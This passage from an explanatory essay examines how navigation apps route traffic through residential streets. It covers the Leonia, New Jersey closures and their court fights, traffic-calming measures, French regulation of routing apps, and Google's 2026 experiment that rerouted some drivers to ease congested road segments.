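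These numbers describe what people complain about, and they can't be used to estimate how often apps cause harm. The researchers looked for stories that already blamed navigation technology, so their collection would leave out streets that became busy because the suburb around them grew, as well as streets that apps had made quieter. The news is also more likely to report a resident's complaint than a commuter saving four minutes.

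The collection also mixes different problems. A truck stuck on a steep gravel road was given bad directions, which a better map would fix. Madrigal's argument is about the other problem, where a long line of cars may be on a residential street because the directions were good, and a better map could make the line longer.

Cabannes's own sample of 69 articles has a different balance, with 39 mentioning safety, 23 congestion and 16 noise or quality of life. One of the best-known cases is Baxter Street in Los Angeles, which has a slope of 32 percent. *Navigation Apps Lead to String of Crashes* (Segarra, April 2018) reported that residents blamed Waze and Google Maps for more traffic and crashes there. Their explanation is plausible, because an app can bring in drivers who have never seen the hill, and it is hard to see oncoming cars from either side of the top.

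Still, a run of crashes on one street is weak evidence about crashes in general. A proper study would compare Baxter Street with similar steep streets that apps didn't recommend, before and after the traffic arrived. It would also count any crashes that drivers avoided by leaving the main road. The evidence about house prices is weak too. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that concentrated traffic could lower property values near large roads, but their simulation doesn't measure prices, and a fall in prices could have many other causes.

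### Driverless cars

Support for Madrigal's prediction about driverless cars comes from models of app use, not from observations of such cars on local streets. Thai and colleagues say their conclusions apply equally to driverless vehicles that look for the shortest path. In their model, such a car is the same as an app user who always follows the advice. If driverless cars replaced drivers who don't use apps, the average trip would therefore be shorter and residential streets would carry more traffic.

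If every car were driverless and chose routes as apps do now, traffic might do poorly, as it did in the Fremont simulation at 100 percent app use. The Pisa simulations suggest that many small streets would have fewer cars, since full use of the navigation services moved traffic toward the main roads.

Driverless cars could make these predictions easier to test. With human drivers, researchers have to guess who used an app and who followed its advice. A company that runs a driverless fleet should have records of the route its software chose for every trip and the streets the car used. A city with access to those records could count the cut-through trips, but it would still need to estimate how the passengers would have traveled without driverless cars.

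## Who can change the routes?

Cities can change the streets, legislatures can regulate the apps, and companies can change the routes. All three have tried, and so far it has been easiest for the companies, partly because they needed the fewest people to agree.

### Leonia closes its side streets

Leonia, New Jersey, is a borough of about 9,000 people beside Interstate 95, about two and a half miles from the George Washington Bridge into New York. Commuters have long used it as a shortcut. In BTPM's *New Jersey Town Restricts Streets From Commuters To Stop Waze Traffic Nightmare* (2018), Mayor Judah Zeigler said that about 4,000 cars used to enter the town during the morning and evening rush hours, rising to 12,000 when traffic backed up at the bridge. He blamed navigation apps, but his comparison is a little unfair to them, since a backup at the bridge would have sent some drivers through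 Leonia before Waze existed.

Starting January 22, 2018, the borough closed about 60 side streets to nonresidents every day from 6 to 10 a.m. and 4 to 9 p.m. Three main roads stayed open to everyone, and outsiders could still use the side streets to reach a home or business in town. Residents hung yellow tags in their cars, and anyone else risked a $200 fine.

Leonia's closures worked by changing the directions that the apps gave everyone, and the fine hardly mattered. The borough's 18 police officers had issued no citations by May, and its attorney later told News 12 New Jersey that Leonia had never enforced the closures. Zeigler explained that Waze and Google Maps would stop using the streets only if access was restricted, so the borough restricted it. ABC7 New York's *New Jersey town closes streets to non-residents during rush hour* reported that the apps no longer suggested the side streets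 on the first day.

Traffic moved back to the main roads, which was all that Zeigler had promised. But local businesses complained of losing customers, and the borough planned clearer signs, as WNYC reported in *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018). Residents of Ridgeland Terrace in neighboring Englewood joined Leonia's merchants in a protest march, according to The Press Group's *Concerns over Leonia road closures*. Weehawken, a nearby town, adopted similar restrictions, and each town that does so makes the problem harder for towns without them.

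### Four years in court

Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer who drove through Leonia on her way home to Edgewater, sued the borough eight days after the closures began. In March the state attorney general's office called the closures "legally invalid" and told Leonia to stop enforcing them, as Olohan reported in *Leonia road closures called 'legally invalid'*. The state Department of Transportation joined the lawsuit in June.

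Judge Peter Bariso struck down the ordinances on August 30, 2018, because Leonia had never obtained approval from the state transportation department. The closures affected Grand Avenue, a state road, and New Jersey law requires the department's approval for any local traffic rule that does so. Bariso set out this narrow reason again that October in *Jacqueline Rosa v. Borough of Leonia* (2018). CBS News reported that the borough also had to take down its signs and tell the apps that the streets were open again.

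Zeigler told reporters that the ruling proved Leonia right about everything except the streets next to Grand Avenue, according to Fox 5 New York's *Judge tosses Leonia's ban on nonresident drivers*. In September the borough passed new ordinances that dealt with those streets separately. The state's transportation commissioner rejected them without reviewing Leonia's evidence, relying on a 1955 legal opinion that towns had no power to create "no through" streets. In March 2020, the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey ordered her to do a proper review (*In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17*).

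She did, and rejected them again. Leonia was still relying on a 1998 traffic report and had no certification from its own engineer. The commissioner also found that the closures would create new traffic problems and hazards. In April 2022, the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey upheld her decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022).

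One of her findings matters beyond Leonia. She wrote that the department's traffic counts showed the borough's rush-hour problems did not come from drivers leaving the highways and cutting through local streets to the bridge. If she was right, Leonia spent four years fighting over the wrong cause. But the court's short opinion doesn't give the dates or method of the counts, and a count at one point can't by itself show where a car is going. The finding is a good reason to doubt the mayor's account, but it doesn't disprove it.

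### Are public roads open to everyone?

*Road Closures and Lawsuits* (Brasuell, 2018) reports that Rosa's complaint accused Leonia of violating the public's freedom of travel. In SSTI's *When Waze clogs the streets, can communities close them to outsiders?* (2018), former New York City traffic commissioner Sam Schwartz raised a similar objection, pointing out that the streets are public and asking where towns would draw the line.

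Waze defended itself with the same idea. In a May 2018 statement, the company said that spreading congestion over "available public roads, big and small" was a universal problem, older than GPS apps. By this reasoning, a small street is available whenever it is legally open, regardless of how many cars it was built for. The company also applauded Leonia for managing its traffic. That was easy to do, because a closure has little effect on an app, which marks the street as restricted and finds the next-best route.

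Rosa argued that if every town copied Leonia, people would have to take a highway to get anywhere. For long trips, that is close to what planners intended when they sorted roads into arterials, collectors and local streets. Her objection is much stronger for short trips like her own, because the closures also applied to people who were driving home to the next town, not escaping a jam on the interstate.

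An anonymous commenter on the technology forum Hacker News made a different case for open streets, arguing that residents don't pay for their roads alone and that they drive on other people's streets whenever they like. The commenter saw quiet streets as a benefit that residents enjoyed only because outsiders didn't know about them. The argument has some merit, but it doesn't mean that every street should carry as much traffic as it physically can. A person can accept that others help pay for a road and still object to a commuter route past a school.

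The mayor cited a 1977 Supreme Court decision that he said let towns restrict their own roads. He presumably meant *County Board of Arlington County v. Richards*, which upheld a rule reserving street parking for residents. Stopping commuters from parking all day restricts them less than stopping them from driving through. The rulings that ended Leonia's closures were based on the state's authority over traffic, so they didn't depend on whether the 1977 decision also covers driving through.

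### Speed bumps, turn bans and tolls

A city can also make its shortcuts slower. Kelcie Ralph, an urban planning professor at Rutgers, wondered why Leonia hadn't done this. In *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (Bloustein School, Rutgers University, 2018), she suggested narrower streets, one-way streets and barriers that divert cars, which would lengthen trips until apps no longer used the shortcuts.

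Cabannes reports that Fremont put up stop signs, built speed bumps and changed the timing of its traffic signals to make the cut-through along Mission Boulevard less attractive. The city also restricted turns and access during the evening rush. An app that picks the fastest route will avoid a street once that street is slow enough.

A speed bump slows residents as much as commuters. Cabannes illustrates this with a small model in which commuters choose between Interstate 680 and a route through Fremont. If the city does nothing, 80 percent stay on the freeway and both routes take 24 minutes (reading the model's units as minutes). If the city slows the local route, its best choice is to add five minutes. The freeway's share then rises to 85 percent, and both routes take 25 minutes.

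A quarter of the cut-through commuters leave, but everyone still on the local route has a slightly longer drive. If Fremont could keep out all the commuters without slowing anyone else, the local route would take only nine minutes. Residents may still think the bumps are worthwhile, because the model counts only time, not noise or danger. A turn ban creates a similar problem unless it exempts residents, and an exemption requires a way to recognize them, such as Leonia's yellow tags.

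Cabannes recommends first testing such measures in a traffic simulation, and the Berkeley group published a simulation of Fremont that anyone can use. Testing first seems sensible because a speed bump on one street can make the next street the new shortcut.

A toll could charge through drivers and exempt residents. Economists call a toll that makes people pay for the harm they cause others a Pigovian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who described the two roads in 1920. Cabannes gives road pricing on San Francisco's Lombard Street as an example, but the city never got to charge the toll because in 2019 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that would have allowed it. It would have been an odd test of the idea anyway, because the crowds on Lombard Street's famous curves are mostly sightseers, who come for the street itself rather than for a faster route.

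### Rules for the apps

France has tried regulating the apps. In 2018 Caroline Janvier, a member of the National Assembly, asked the transport minister what the government would do about Waze sending drivers onto secondary roads. She argued that towns couldn't solve the problem individually. The reply, printed with her question, *Effets collatéraux du développement de Waze sur le réseau secondaire*, cited EU Regulation 2015/962, which already required real-time traffic services to take account of official traffic plans and temporary traffic measures.

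This could give a town a simpler tool than Leonia's threat to fine drivers. The town could publish a plan showing which streets are for through traffic, and apps would have to take account of it, though not necessarily follow it. The minister also admitted that many traffic orders didn't exist in a digital form that an app could use.

Regulation 2022/670 has since replaced the 2015 rules. In France, a draft decree from the Ministère de l'aménagement du territoire et de la décentralisation, *Décret relatif à la numérisation des données et informations de circulation*, would require road managers and traffic authorities to record their traffic rules digitally. It would place no duty on the apps. Starting with public bodies is probably right, since a company can't respect a restriction that exists only on paper in a town hall, but it means that towns have work to do before they get any protection.

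France's rules on emissions are more specific. According to Climate Change Laws of the World's summary of *Decree No 2022-1119 relating to digital travel assistance services* (2022), apps such as Google Maps and Waze must show at least the greenhouse gases and air pollutants each suggested route would produce. Apps that combine several kinds of transport must highlight the routes with the lowest greenhouse gas emissions.

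The Connexion's *Why GPS apps will not always suggest the fastest route in France* described a stronger rule, under which apps must suggest the greenest car route "rather than the fastest". The summary of the decree doesn't go that far, since highlighting a train journey in a list is quite different from replacing a driver's usual route.

The decree applies article L. 1115-8-1 of the French transport code, which also contains a rule meant to discourage heavy use of secondary roads that weren't designed for through traffic. However, the duties in the decree's summary all concern emissions, and none limits traffic on village streets. Such a limit would be hard to enforce because any one suggestion to take a back road is harmless, and a regulator could judge the total effect only with the companies' trip data.

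Greener directions might even make quiet streets busier. The Connexion expected apps to avoid some fast motorway stretches to save fuel, which could push those cars onto smaller roads.

Fuel-saving routes also wouldn't end selfish routing. *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance*, from the University of Minnesota's Center for Transportation Studies, distinguishes between minimizing each driver's emissions, as Google's fuel-saving routes do, and minimizing emissions for the whole network. If many drivers choose the same low-emission road, they can congest it, and cars in congested traffic emit more per mile. Madrigal described the same problem with routes that minimize each driver's travel time.

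### Google changes the routes

At the end of Madrigal's essay, Bayen proposed that apps cooperate to spread drivers over different routes. Google has now tried a version of this by itself. *The power of collaboration*, by software engineers Arora and Kreidieh (2026), describes a six-month experiment in ten large US cities, which Google published in *Nature Cities* that July. Bayen and Cabannes were among the collaborators. A Hacker News commenter listed the cities as Atlanta, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles, Miami, New York, Philadelphia, Salt Lake City, San Francisco and Seattle.

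In each city, the researchers picked about 100 regularly congested road segments and added a penalty to them in the Google Maps algorithm. If a trip had an alternative with a similar travel time on similar kinds of road, the app now ranked that route higher. This works much like a Pigovian tax, except that nobody pays. The algorithm treats the bottleneck as slightly worse for the driver than it is, which brings the suggested route closer to one that is good for everybody.

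Google turned the new routing on for the whole city one day and off the next. This avoided a problem with giving it to a random half of drivers, who would have shared roads with the other half. If the new routes had relieved a highway, both groups would have benefited, and comparing them would have missed that shared benefit.

The experiment changed fewer than 2 percent of the trips Google observed. The median speed increase on the targeted segments, averaged across the cities, was about 2 percent, and fuel consumption rates there fell by 0.5 to 1 percent. On all affected segments, including those that gained traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35 percent, and by 0.5 percent at the busiest times of day.

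These gains are tiny for an individual driver. A stretch of road that used to take five minutes would take about six seconds less at the 2 percent rate, and a twenty-minute trip would be about four seconds shorter at the 0.35 percent rate. But they add up across a large city, and Arora and Kreidieh estimate that they could cut greenhouse gas emissions by thousands of tons per city each year. Average speeds rose even when the measurement included the roads that took the extra cars, as one would expect if the usual routes were leaving traffic short of the social optimum.

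Unlike the earlier evidence, the experiment measures what happens on real city streets when an app stops giving every driver the fastest route. It compares two versions of Google Maps, so it can't show how traffic would flow if nobody had an app.

### Why Google didn't need its rivals

Madrigal thought it would be hard to persuade competitors to cooperate. Google could avoid this problem because it has enough users to relieve a bottleneck by redirecting a small share of them. Drivers whose new route takes about as long as the old one have hardly any reason to switch to Apple Maps, and may never notice the difference.

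Google is like a herder who owns enough of the animals in Madrigal's pasture to benefit from holding some of them back. It doesn't keep the whole benefit, since Arora and Kreidieh say that roads also get faster for drivers who don't use navigation, and the same is true for people who use a rival's app. A small company would annoy its customers just as much with each changed route, but nearly all the benefit would go to people who don't use its app.

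Rival apps could also undo some of the gain. When a bottleneck gets faster, they may send more cars through it. The measured results already include any rerouting those apps did on the same day, but a larger change would free more road space for them to fill. It would also require bigger sacrifices from Google's own users. If the better pattern for the city made some of them drive five minutes longer, they would have a good reason to switch apps, and the commercial problem that Madrigal saw would return.

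### Drivers, residents and city governments

Smith (2026) covered the story on RedState, a conservative news site, under the headline *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*. "The long way" is a harsh description of routes with similar travel times, but the times weren't necessarily equal, and Google's summary doesn't include the average delay for redirected drivers. Some Hacker News commenters also asked whether an ethics board had reviewed the study.

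Public authorities have steered drivers in real time without asking for their consent since at least the 1950s, when the New Jersey Turnpike had some of the first electronic message signs. But a driver can see a sign and decide to ignore it, while someone using Google Maps reasonably assumes that the app is trying to save them time. A label such as "about a minute slower, eases traffic" would address most of the objection, though it might also reduce the effect because some people would refuse the slower route.

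Residents of the roads that gained traffic had even less say. In Atlanta, the changed routes moved cars off a central highway and onto many roads, mostly around the edge of the region. The algorithm looked for alternatives on similar types of road, so it was less likely to send highway traffic down a residential street, a safeguard that ordinary fastest-route directions lack. Still, Google's evidence that these roads coped is that average speeds stayed high and emissions stayed low. Neither figure measures noise or the difficulty of crossing the street, the complaints that started the argument about apps.

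Another Hacker News commenter asked whether Google had worked with city planners, and worried about trucks in neighborhoods that weren't built for them. Arora and Kreidieh describe choosing the cities for their congestion and available data, and mention no part for city governments in choosing the roads. Google redirected traffic around roughly a thousand road segments by changing its own software. By contrast, a New Jersey town must notify a neighboring town before adopting a traffic rule that affects the neighbor's roads. If the rule affects a state road, the town must also send the state an engineer's certification and, where appropriate, traffic and crash data. Leonia spent years defending restrictions on some 55 streets and lost, partly because it never supplied that certification.

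Most of those rules exist for good reasons, since a town that diverts traffic from its own streets can cause a jam in the next town. Google can at least see the effects on both towns, which Leonia couldn't. But a city might reasonably want to choose which roads receive the extra cars, or to rule out streets near schools. Google could allow this without giving up much, because there are usually several ways around a bottleneck.

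It is also uncertain how long the gains would last. The experiment ran for six months, but the new routing alternated with the old one, so commuters had little chance to learn that a congested highway had become faster. If the change were permanent, some commuters might return to the highway, and others might start driving at rush hour because the trip was less unpleasant. Cabannes raised a similar possibility to explain why the I-210 got no faster when more cars left it. Google could find out by leaving the new routing on for a year in some cities and off in others, and measuring the number of trips as well as speeds.
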